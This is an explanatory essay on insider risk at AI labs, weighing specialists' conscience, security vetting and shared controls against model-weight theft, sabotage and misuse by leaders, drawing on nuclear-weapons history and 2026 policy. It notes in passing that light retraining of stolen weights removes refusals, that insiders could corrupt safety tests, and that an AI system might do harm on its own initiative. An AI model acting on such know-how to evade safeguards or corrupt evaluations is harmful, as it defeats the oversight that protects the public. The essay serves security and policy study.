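# Can specialists be trusted to prevent the misuse of advanced AI? Insider risk, vetting and the record of past technology races

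## Who the specialists are and what they are asked to prevent

A handful of companies develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known of these companies, usually called AI labs, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each depends on specialists, people with the training to build, run, secure or evaluate advanced AI systems. Most specialists work for a lab as employees or contractors. Their work puts them in a position to prevent misuse, which means deliberate harmful use of an AI system, but also to commit it themselves. People disagree about how far society can rely on them.

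Misuse always involves a person, but an AI system may also do harm on its own initiative. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the reports that labs owe regulators, treats that danger separately from the danger of disloyal staff.

### The workforce and its access

Anthropic had around 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). It had about 940 at the end of 2024, according to the registration statement for its stock-market listing, cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. At least four-fifths of the staff had therefore worked there for less than 21 months, and few of them can have known each other for long.

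The count for OpenAI is less certain. In March 2026 The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026* carried a Financial Times report that the company had 4,500 staff and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. The Financial Times relied on two people with knowledge of the plan, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Arroyo (2026), in *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*, notes that Elon Musk has merged xAI with his rocket company SpaceX. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* puts SpaceX's workforce at 22,000, but that includes people who work on rockets and satellites as well as on AI. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams are also part of much larger companies, whose total headcounts do not show the size of the labs.

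Headcounts are only a rough measure of specialists because they include salespeople and recruiters and leave out contractors. All the labs together probably have thousands of specialists, but only some of them can access a lab's most sensitive assets.

The most important of those assets are the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who directs the Meselson Center at the research organisation RAND, explained why thieves would want them. Nevo cited estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model costs very little by comparison. Anyone who copies the weights avoids both the cost of training and the developer's safeguards. The lab can no longer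 monitor what the user asks, and a modest amount of further training stops the model from refusing dangerous requests.

Specialists can often reach much more than the model weights. Delaney and colleagues list training infrastructure, the systems that run safety tests, security controls and private code. Staff also use models that the public does not yet have. Anthropic's employees had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic then gave it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before releasing it. Some staff also work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public product's safety filters. Researchers need these to measure what a model could do if misused,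 so serious safety testing requires giving some staff access to them.

An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or secrets. Insider risk is the chance that an insider uses that access to cause harm, whether deliberately or through carelessness. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on what the security profession's experience with people can teach about AI, uses "insider" more narrowly, for a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. The wider sense suits employers better because they seldom know in advance which people will betray their trust. Martin and Mercer point out that most known human insiders became harmful only after joining, rather than joining with hostile plans.

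Staff can let an attacker in through ordinary carelessness. Nevo described a USB cable, sold for $180, with a hidden device that lets a remote attacker control any computer it is plugged into. He was sure that if someone left one on a technology company's cable shelf, a member of staff would use it.

### Three kinds of misuse

Specialists are asked to prevent **misuse by outsiders**, such as a criminal group or foreign state that might steal a model, or get access as a customer and bypass the safeguards. Anthropic's listing documents gave cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons as examples of what such users might attempt, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Specialists write the filters, test them, watch for suspicious use and guard the weights. Their interests mostly match their employer's in this work, so a specialist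 who reports an attack is doing the job and risks little.

**Misuse by one rogue insider.** Delaney and colleagues sort the possible harm into sabotage of the lab's research, theft of the weights, and direct use of a model for something catastrophic, such as a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. In this case, both the culprit and the most likely witnesses are specialists. Among the advantages an insider has over an outsider, Martin and Mercer mention legitimate access, knowledge of the security arrangements and sometimes authority over colleagues. They add that insiders typically acquire more access than their role gives them.

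Insider risk overlaps with outside attack because the most dangerous insiders, in their judgement, are those whom a capable outside power recruits and directs. Anthropic made the same connection in its IPO filing, where, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, it warned investors that people might seek jobs there under a false identity and that outsiders might pressure employees to share sensitive data.

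**Misuse by the people in charge.** A lab's leaders might use a model for their own ends, or a government customer might use one against its own population. Anthropic has long raised the possibility of governments building surveillance technology with AI, and Hindustan Times notes that it did so again in its filing. In these cases, specialists are asked to help with the misuse rather than prevent it. The instruction comes through the proper channels, the access is authorised, and the security department answers to the people it would have to stop. The specialists do have leverage, because the leadership needs their work.

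The specialists have little formal power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that a company organised by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. A special class of shares for other employees carries votes only on "certain limited matters". The main check on the founders is a trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and which generally has the authority to elect a majority of the board. Under this structure, staff can object to a leadership decision but cannot vote it down.

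A safeguard against one of these dangers may do nothing about another, or may make it worse. Close monitoring of employees, for example, is a sensible precaution against theft, but it would also help a leadership with something to hide find out who had been talking to a regulator.

### What a specialist can do

Against misuse, a specialist can do four things.

- Notice it. Everything else depends on this, and it takes both access and skill. An engineer who sees only one component of a project may have no way to tell what the whole is for.
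- Refuse to take part. A refusal stops the work if the person is hard to replace, and otherwise delays it by the time it takes to find someone else.
- Report it to someone who can act, inside or outside the organisation. This is whistleblowing, and its effect depends largely on who receives the report.
- Resign. A resignation withdraws the person's labour and may draw attention to the reason, but it also removes a witness and a possible objector from the building.

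Employees who resign can lose a lot of money. Hill.com, a firm that tracks private-company shares, estimated that about 5,100 of Anthropic's employees held stakes worth more than $1 million after the listing, IBTimes UK reports. Much of that wealth is only on paper. On 30 June 2026, the company's outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion more than their purchase price, according to IBTimes UK. Options that holders could already exercise accounted for $50.1 billion of that. The rest depended on further conditions, which at most companies include staying in the job. The same wealth presumably makes an employee harder to bribe, but it does nothing to prevent theft driven by blackmail or personal conviction, two of the other motives that Nevo named.

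A specialist can cause misuse by stealing a model, leaking secrets, sabotaging a model or using one without authority. Stealing means copying the weights or the code that produced them. A leaker may act for money or on principle, and may see the leak as whistleblowing while the employer sees it as theft. A saboteur might poison training data or corrupt safety tests, and Delaney and colleagues warn that such tampering could compound from one generation of models to the next and be hard to detect. Unauthorised use may leave no file missing, since an employee with a helpful-only model could ask it for help with a cyberattack during an ordinary working day.

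Specialists need largely the same access to prevent misuse as they would need to commit it. Someone without access to a model's weights cannot steal them, but is also badly placed to notice a colleague stealing them.

### The chance that at least one person acts

The size of the staff affects the chance of betrayal and the chance of a report in the same way. Suppose that *n* people each have a probability *p* of doing a certain thing, and that their choices are independent, so that one person's decision has no bearing on another's. The chance that a given person does not do it is 1 − *p*. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one person acts is therefore:

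1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1,000 people have access and each has a 0.1% chance of betraying the lab in a given year, the chance of at least one betrayal that year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If 100 people are taking part in some wrong and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

These inputs are illustrative, and the result moves a long way when they change:

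| Number of people | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 18% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 64% |
| 100 | 1% | 9.5% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5,300 | 41% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

Nevo used the same calculation to argue for cutting the number of people who can read the weights. He said that no chief executive has 50 employees they could trust with 98% confidence, and that even 50 such people would leave almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. The remaining 2% doubt about each person reflects how well anyone can know a colleague, not an observed rate of theft. At a rate of 0.1%, the same 50 people would give a chance of about 5%.

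The chance of theft depends on how many people can reach the weights, while the chance of a report depends on how many know about the wrong. A lab that lets 50 people read its weights instead of 5,300 lowers the chance of theft from near certainty to 4.9%, if *p* is 0.1%. A leadership that confines a scheme to 10 participants instead of 100 lowers the chance of a report from 87% to 18%, if *p* is 2%. Security officers call the practice of giving each person only the information their own task needs compartmentalisation, and it can hide wrongdoing as well as protect legitimate secrets.

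These estimates also assume that people act independently, which is often a poor assumption. A foreign intelligence service may approach many employees in one year and none in the next. Suppose that each of the 1,000 people has a 1% chance of betrayal in one year out of ten and no chance in the other nine. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one betrayal in a random year is 10%, down from 63% if people acted independently. Similarly, suppose that in half of all workplaces everyone is too fearful or too loyal to report, and in the other half each person has a 4% chance of reporting. The average is still 2%, but the chance that 100 participants produce a report falls from 87% to 49%. Colleagues who share an employer, a set of beliefs and a large stake in the share price are unlikely to decide independently.

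With those reservations, a large staff is more likely than a small one to include both a thief and a whistleblower. But the thief needs to copy the weights only once, and nobody can retrieve the copy, whereas the whistleblower's report achieves nothing until somebody with power believes it and acts.

### Three positions and what divides them

One position is that specialists' own judgement and conscience protect against misuse, because they understand the systems best and powerful people need them. A second is that specialists deserve this trust only after vetting like that required of people who handle state secrets or nuclear weapons. A third is that no safeguard should depend on one person's loyalty, however carefully that person was chosen, and that labs should rely on measures such as shared control of critical actions and strict security levels for model weights.

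Five questions of fact divide them:

- How have scientists behaved when earlier research led towards weapons? The argument from conscience needs a record of people who objected in time for it to matter.
- How often do insiders at AI labs betray trust? The formula gives alarming or reassuring answers depending on *p*, and the known cases are the main evidence for its value.
- Does vetting find the people who go on to betray trust, given that most of them turn after they join?
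- When AI staff have objected to something their employer was doing, did anything change?
- Will labs still need human specialists? Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, while engineers spent more of their time directing and reviewing its work. If a project that once took 100 people needs only 10, fewer people are in a position to steal from it, and fewer can refuse to carry it out.

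## The case for relying on specialists' judgement and conscience

A company or government that wants to misuse advanced AI needs help from people who understand it, and some of those people will refuse, object or warn others. The case for relying on these specialists is that they have skills that documents do not convey, are scarce enough to make demands, learn of dangers before regulators do, and share professional norms.

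### Skills that documents do not convey

Most people who can ride a bicycle cannot explain how they do it. The chemist Michael Polanyi called such skill tacit knowledge. Dennis explains in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Polanyi had a political reason for drawing attention to it. He feared that states, especially Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union, were destroying the freedom of science. If research depended on personal knowledge, no state could take possession of it, and only working scientists could manage it.

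The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, anyone who wanted the bomb later would partly have to reinvent it. More recently, Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

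Much of the evidence comes from interviews with nearly fifty current or retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, described in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* written with Spinardi. The designers used computer simulations of up to a million lines of code. One of them estimated that the programs explained 95% of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50%. For the rest, they relied on what they called judgement, a feel for which results to trust. One designer had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook and failed. A newcomer with a background in the relevant physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to complete the training. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s.

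Countries that obtained bomb designs or equipment still had to acquire the skills to build a bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the United States was about to test. Soviet designers took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* Part of the delay arose because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. Iraq bought much of the equipment it wanted from Western companies, but it still had no bomb in 1991, some fifteen years after its programme began. MacKenzie attributes this largely to a lack of skilled staff, although Israel had also bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

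Dennis adds a case from inside the United States, the Livermore weapons laboratory, founded in 1952. Its first two tests failed even though it had access to everything the older laboratory at Los Alamos had written down. Inexperience was only part of the reason, because its designers were also trying out new materials and techniques.

Dennis and MacKenzie also give reasons for caution. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower and more expensive but probably does not stop it. MacKenzie points out that people in later programmes know a bomb is possible, that they can learn some of the same skills in civil nuclear power, and that a crude weapon might require fewer of those skills. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an experiment in which Livermore asked three young physicists, chosen for their ignorance of the subject, to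 design a weapon. They had only unclassified sources, but experienced designers told them how their proposed tests would turn out. Building a weapon from a paper design would also require the skills of machinists and technicians.

Skills can also stop being scarce. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine that does the copying.

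In AI, tacit knowledge protects much less against theft than against leaders who want something new built. Every nuclear weapon needs skilled people to make it, but a trained AI model is a set of files, and a thief who copies the weights does not need the skills that produced them. Leaders who want a more capable model, or want to adapt one to an unusual purpose, still depend on people who know how to do it.

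AI models may be able to collect some of this knowledge. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) presents evidence that models trained on text can infer unspoken know-how from experts' behaviour and help pass it on to novices. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises more sceptical work by Collins and Thorne, who argue that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using knowledge formed in conversation within small, closed groups, and that language models cannot currently access this knowledge. Both claims could be true. If so, a lab could extract the skills for particular tasks long before it could replace the researchers who choose which tasks are worth doing.

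### The bargaining power of scarce staff

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said in 2019 that AI researchers should "vote with their feet" and avoid companies whose aims they disagreed with. He reasoned that researchers were scarce, so each of them had a lot of power. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) developed this into an analysis of what such staff could achieve.

For Belfield, a side's bargaining power depends on how much it can make the other side lose if talks break down, and on how well it can limit or bear its own losses. He thought that AI staff were well placed in most respects. Their employers could not easily replace them or keep operating with very few staff. The products needed constant maintenance, and the largest companies sold to consumers, whose opinion mattered to them. But few employees belonged to a union, and non-disclosure agreements stopped many from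 speaking publicly even after they left. On autonomous weapons, Belfield treated employees as a third party with a veto, alongside company managers and the US government.

He expected universities to train many more AI researchers, which would weaken the staff's position unless demand grew as fast. He left open whether it would. He also doubted that newcomers would share the outlook of people who had spent years at the same small conferences.

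By 2026 employees' veto on military work looked weak. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) describe in *The implicated scientist* leading technology companies that once kept military work as quiet as possible and now announce it, despite employee protests. They also report that the potential value of the US Department of Defense's AI spending rose from $269 million in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2023. A military contract is not in itself misuse, and some specialists are glad to work on one. But objectors did not get their way, even though researchers' salaries remained high, suggesting their skills were still in demand. Scarce skills do not give employees a veto unless enough of them agree and act together.

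One objection is that an employer can replace anyone who refuses. If a project needs *k* people and *N* people have the skills for it, it stops only if more than *N* − *k* of them refuse. There were roughly 50 good American bomb designers in the late 1980s. With a pool of that size, 31 refusals would stop a project that needs 20 people. The estimates of the AI talent pool that Belfield cites run from 22,400 to 300,000. At the lowest figure, stopping the same project would take 22,381 refusals.

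That comparison overstates how replaceable a lab's staff are, because the estimates count people with general AI skills. Far fewer people can do a particular job on a leading lab's systems, and a new recruit has to learn those systems. Still, Anthropic grew more than fivefold in 21 months, which shows that a lab with money can recruit quickly.

Defenders of the argument reply that a delay is worth having. Dennis makes this point about weapons programmes, where a delay gives diplomacy and economic pressure time to work. A delay of some months at an AI lab could likewise give a board, a court or a regulator time to step in, provided one of them knows what is happening.

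Money can make specialists more willing to refuse, or less. Belfield observed that well-paid staff can afford to leave and can find similar pay elsewhere. But resigning can mean giving up valuable stock options. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia list salaries, research funding, travel and social status among the benefits that tie AI researchers to the system they might object to. They add that people early in their careers face constraints that tenured professors do not, and that international students may run greater risks than local ones by protesting. The junior staff who do much of the work may therefore have the most to lose by refusing.

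### What insiders know first

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies held substantial non-public information about what their systems could do, how well the protective measures worked and how serious the risks were. They added that the companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. The signatories argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable.

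The law has changed since then, and labs must now give regulators some reports on how they use their models internally. But the labs write those reports, and the officials who receive them may be unable to check them. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey of national-security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology, includes the comment that policymakers depend on industry voices and have "no independent capacity for evaluation". An employee who knows that a report is wrong can alert officials to errors they may have no other way to find.

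Even a silent resignation can inform people who cannot inspect a system themselves. Suppose that one project in ten is dangerous, and that somebody resigns in protest from 20% of the dangerous projects and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, there would be protest resignations from 20 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9 of the 900 harmless ones. Outsiders who learn of such a resignation can therefore raise their estimate of the chance that the project is dangerous from 10% to 69% (20 in 29).

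This works only if outsiders can recognise a protest. Suppose that a tenth of all projects, dangerous or not, also lose somebody for ordinary reasons, and that confidentiality agreements stop people from explaining why they left. An outsider who sees a departure should then raise their estimate of the chance of danger to only about 22%. The figures are invented, but they show why the signatories asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risk. The signatories also asked companies not to punish critics by interfering with financial benefits they had already earned. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

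Knowing more than outsiders does not make someone a good judge of what to do. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought about six theoretical physicists could solve the atomic bomb's theoretical problems. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000. George Kistiakowsky, a professor of chemistry at Harvard, expected a fission bomb to be one-tenth as effective as a chemical one, while physicists calculated that it would be at least a thousand times as powerful. MacKenzie recounts both misjudgements, and both were about questions within or close to the men's own fields. Scientific training does even less to prepare someone to judge whether a rival country is about to catch up or whether a government will use a technology responsibly.

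A defender can answer that specialists only have to recognise a technical fact, such as a model failing a safety test, and pass it to people whose job is to weigh it, which does not require political wisdom. This answer is good when the specialist reports a danger, but less convincing when the specialist alone decides to stop a project or leak a model, because nobody else can then correct a mistake.

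### Professional norms without a licence

Doctors have a protection that AI researchers lack. A licensing body can take away a doctor's right to practise, so a doctor whose employer demands something unethical can reply that complying would end their career. The employer gains little by looking for a replacement, because the same rule applies to every other doctor. Licensing therefore partly answers the objection that specialists who refuse can simply be replaced.

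Engineering has a weaker version of this, because American states license engineers who offer their services to the public, but most let a manufacturer's own employees work without a licence. A specialist at an AI lab is in much the same position as those employees.

Belfield notes that several thousand researchers signed the Asilomar AI Principles in 2017 and that more than a dozen other sets of principles followed. But no organisation can bar someone from the field for ignoring them. The nearest equivalent is an informal sanction such as a boycott. In April 2018 fifty researchers announced a boycott of the South Korean university KAIST over its work with an arms company, and the university soon made clear that it would not develop autonomous weapons. Such a boycott hurts a university that needs partners abroad, but it may have little effect on a company with its own researchers and computers.

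Licensing AI specialists would be difficult because many people learn the skills without a formal qualification, and someone would have to decide which work required a licence. Most licensing bodies also get their powers from a government, so they would be a poor defence if that government misused the technology.

AI specialists don't need a licence to practise, so their professional norms are only as strong as their own convictions. Surveys suggest that they do have moral objections to some work, but that these depend a good deal on how an employer presents it. CSET's *Cool Projects or Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine*, a survey published in 2021 by a research centre at Georgetown University, asked AI professionals about projects funded by the US Department of Defense. They were more willing to work on humanitarian applications than on battlefield ones, and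 more willing if the money paid only for basic research, which has no particular use in view. Around 40% said that a defensive purpose, or stronger commitments to safety and privacy, would make them more willing.

Conscience may be a weak safeguard if an employer can avoid specialists' objections by describing the same work differently. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia discuss an analysis by Widder and colleagues of the department's calls for research proposals between 2007 and 2023. Widder and colleagues found signs that proposals in the "basic research" programmes were more likely to succeed if they matched military objectives, and concluded that the category gives scientists a moral shelter while still enlisting them in a military agenda.

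People also choose where to work, and those who object most may never join a lab or may leave before the critical moment. In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16% of people working in AI had left a company because they thought its products might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. These departures are evidence of conscience, but they also left the companies with fewer objectors. Other specialists join companies whose work some of their peers might object to. For example, the chief scientist of Helsing, a German company that makes AI-enabled military drones, formerly helped to run Facebook's AI research laboratory.

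Such departures can greatly reduce the chance that anyone speaks up. Suppose 100 people are taking part in some wrongdoing, and 20 of them each have a 10% chance of reporting it while the other 80 never would. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. If 15 of the 20 have already resigned over earlier disagreements and the lab has replaced them with people who would never report it, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%.

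Some specialists who leave a lab may still act as a safeguard by advising regulators or testing models from outside, though they can no longer see what the lab is doing. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia put more weight on collective action than on individual departures, and recommend unions, coalitions and protest within people's own workplaces. That would keep objectors inside the lab, but only if the employer does not dismiss them and they still object after some years there.

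## The case for vetted specialists: clearances and reliability programmes

No licensing body enforces ethical standards for AI specialists, and an employer may learn how strong a specialist's conscience is only in a crisis. Supporters of vetting want someone independent to investigate specialists' lives before a lab gives them sensitive access, and to keep checking afterwards. They could copy governments, which use security clearances for people who handle classified information and add reliability programmes for people who handle nuclear weapons.

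### How someone gets a US clearance

People cannot apply for a US security clearance on their own. A federal agency, or a contractor approved for classified work, has to sponsor them for a post that requires a clearance. The applicant must normally be a US citizen. A foreigner with a rare and necessary skill can get only a limited authorisation, no higher than Secret, the level below Top Secret.

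The applicant fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), which runs to more than 100 pages. It covers up to ten years of homes, jobs and schools, along with relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use, arrests and some aspects of mental health. Lying on the form is a crime, and it often harms an application more than the hidden fact would have.

Investigators then check the answers. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out about 95% of the federal government's background investigations, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025). The depth of the investigation depends on the post. Reforms that began in 2018 sort posts into a low tier with no access to secrets, a moderate tier for access up to Secret, and a high tier for Top Secret. Investigators rely mostly on records for a Secret clearance, but for Top Secret they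 also interview the applicant and people who know them, such as neighbours, colleagues and former spouses. Some agencies add a polygraph test.

An official called an adjudicator weighs the results under Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which has 13 guidelines. They cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology. Each guideline lists reasons for concern and facts that can reduce it. For example, heavy debt counts against an applicant, but less so if a medical emergency caused it and the applicant is paying it off.

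The adjudicator has to judge the "whole person" rather than add up points. This means considering how serious and recent any misconduct was, how old the applicant was at the time, whether they have changed, and whether anyone could use the misconduct to put pressure on them. If doubt remains, the adjudicator must refuse clearance.

An applicant facing refusal receives a written statement of reasons and can answer it. A contractor's employee can also ask for a hearing before an administrative judge and then go to an appeal board. Since the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, the courts have rarely reconsidered the merits of a refusal.

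Until recently, the government reinvestigated holders of a Top Secret clearance about every five years and holders of a Secret clearance every ten. Continuous vetting has largely replaced these reviews. Computers check records throughout a person's service and alert security staff to events such as an arrest. People still have to follow up on the alerts. In one quarter of 2026, the number of pending cases in which an alert called for further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, written by the officials in charge of the reforms.

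### How many people hold clearances and how long they wait

A little over four million people were eligible for access to classified information in 2019. The *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* distinguishes people who have access from those who are only eligible. The Performance Accountability Council reports a steady increase since then at the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The Council's count leaves out four intelligence agencies and includes some people who have left.

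Employees of private companies wait a long time. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, gives these average times for a first clearance:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

Official figures show shorter times. The Performance Accountability Council puts the average investigation at 40 days for the moderate tier and 60 for the high tier, down from 68 and 157. But these figures cover government staff as well as contractors, leave out the slowest 10% of cases, and exclude adjudication, which takes up more than half of the time in the table. GAO also found that 86% of the official timeliness statistics it checked for one quarter of 2024 were inaccurate, a third of them by 20% or more, and that much of the data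 reported between 2020 and 2024 made the process look faster than it was.

An eight-month wait would be awkward for an AI lab. Anthropic added about 4,400 people in 21 months, or roughly 200 a month. If every recruit had needed a Top Secret clearance, about 1,700 would have been waiting at any one time. Government agencies reduce the delay by letting most new staff start work after a few quick checks, while the full investigation continues. If a lab gave recruits access to model weights on the same terms, it would be exposed during the months when it knew least about them.

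Britain's closest equivalent to a Top Secret clearance is Developed Vetting. Officials check criminal, credit and Security Service records, and a vetting officer interviews the applicant at length about family, money, relationships, drink and drugs. The biggest difference is that British vetting depends more on how long someone has lived in the country, usually ten years at this level, than on citizenship, though some posts are open only to British nationals. The holder and their line manager complete a security appraisal each year.

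### What a nuclear reliability programme adds

A clearance is a judgement about a person's loyalty, honesty and vulnerability to pressure. People who guard, maintain or could launch nuclear weapons must also be fit for the work each day they do it, and a divorce, a new medicine or a week without sleep can make them unfit. The US armed forces and the Department of Energy therefore run personnel reliability programmes, which provide ongoing medical, psychological and behavioural screening.

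Members of the Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program already hold a high-level clearance. Every year they have a medical and psychological assessment and a review by their supervisor. They also take random drug and alcohol tests, and must report worrying changes in themselves and their colleagues. A supervisor who has doubts about someone can take them off sensitive work at once while doctors and managers investigate, and many of these removals are temporary.

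Private companies can run such schemes too. Operators of American nuclear power stations carry out drug tests under federal rules and train staff to notice and report odd behaviour. An AI lab could use similar measures for the few people who can copy model weights or switch off safeguards.

Reliability programmes keep assessing staff after they are hired, which one-off checks do not. Martin and Mercer observe that most known insiders turned harmful after joining, which suggests that the years after hiring matter more than the hiring decision. Colleagues may notice drinking, resentment or sudden wealth long before any of it reaches a public record, but they are less likely to notice a calm employee who copies files out of conviction. The duty to report can also backfire if people hide their troubles for fear of losing their posts. Nuclear forces supplement screening with the two-person rule,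 which forbids anyone to carry out a critical action alone.

### Why supporters want vetting at AI labs

An ordinary background check covers a candidate's identity, qualifications and criminal record. Someone working for a foreign state may pass easily, because they are using their own name and have a real degree and a clean record. The warning signs may be a secret payment or a relative whom a foreign government can threaten. Commercial investigators are unlikely to find either, but an intelligence agency may already have a file on the person.

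State law also makes vetting harder. Most of the leading labs have their headquarters in California, where an employer who hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, said in Senate testimony that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment (cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, July 2026).

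Clearances would also let labs receive secret warnings. An intelligence agency that learns of a plan to recruit a lab's engineers can normally share the details only with people who have clearances. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society, calls for governments to share classified threat intelligence with labs and for vetting adapted to sensitive AI access. Better sharing of threats and incidents came second in its ranking by importance, but vetting did not make the top ten. Most of the top ten are technical or organisational measures, and several contributors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services. A lab needs only a few cleared security staff and executives to receive a warning, so this benefit does not justify clearing every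 researcher.

Third, cleared specialists could help test models against classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued in November 2026 that outside testing organisations cannot replace government reviews, partly because they lack clearances, as reported in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

Vetting can also reach a company's leaders. An American company that wants approval for classified work must get clearances for its most senior managers. A corporate security department has much less power over them. "Security teams don't have a veto", a recruiter told Reuters in The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. The danger extends to senior staff. In November 2026 the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia resigned amid reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him, and the board reinstated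 him 11 days later, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Vetting is meant to lower *p*, the chance in the earlier formula that a given person betrays the lab. If 1,000 people have access and vetting halves *p* from 0.1% to 0.05%, the chance of at least one betrayal in a year falls from 63% to 39%. If only 50 people have access, it falls from 4.9% to 2.5%. The halving is an assumption, and we need to check the record of clearances to see whether a reduction of roughly that size is realistic.

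Even a perfect check on loyalty would do little to prevent misuse by the people in charge. A government that grants clearances can also withdraw them, sometimes wrongly, so employees who need one to work have a new reason not to offend that government. Vetting therefore protects better against theft than against a government customer that wants help with something its own citizens would oppose.

### What changed in 2026

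Governments grant clearances for access to classified information or for sensitive government posts. A lab's model weights are ordinarily not classified, and its jobs are ordinarily not government posts, so most lab staff cannot be sponsored for a clearance. The proposals of 2026 mostly borrow from the clearance system without extending it to everyone.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in early June, President Trump gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced AI. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", as well as sharing threat intelligence and improving security at data centres. Vetting is optional for both sides, and the memorandum sets no standard for it.

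According to The Straits Times, AI companies have been hiring former intelligence officers to guard against spies, mostly on salaries of $200,000 to $500,000. OpenAI advertised for a senior investigator with counterintelligence skills, and Anthropic for an engineer to track sophisticated attackers. Requiring researchers themselves to hold clearances would be a much larger step than hiring people to catch spies.

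A week after the memorandum, the government took a far blunter approach to foreign staff. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order covered people inside the United States, because American export law can treat releasing technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export").

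The order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic said it was not technically feasible to block only foreigners at short notice, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), so it disabled both models for every customer.

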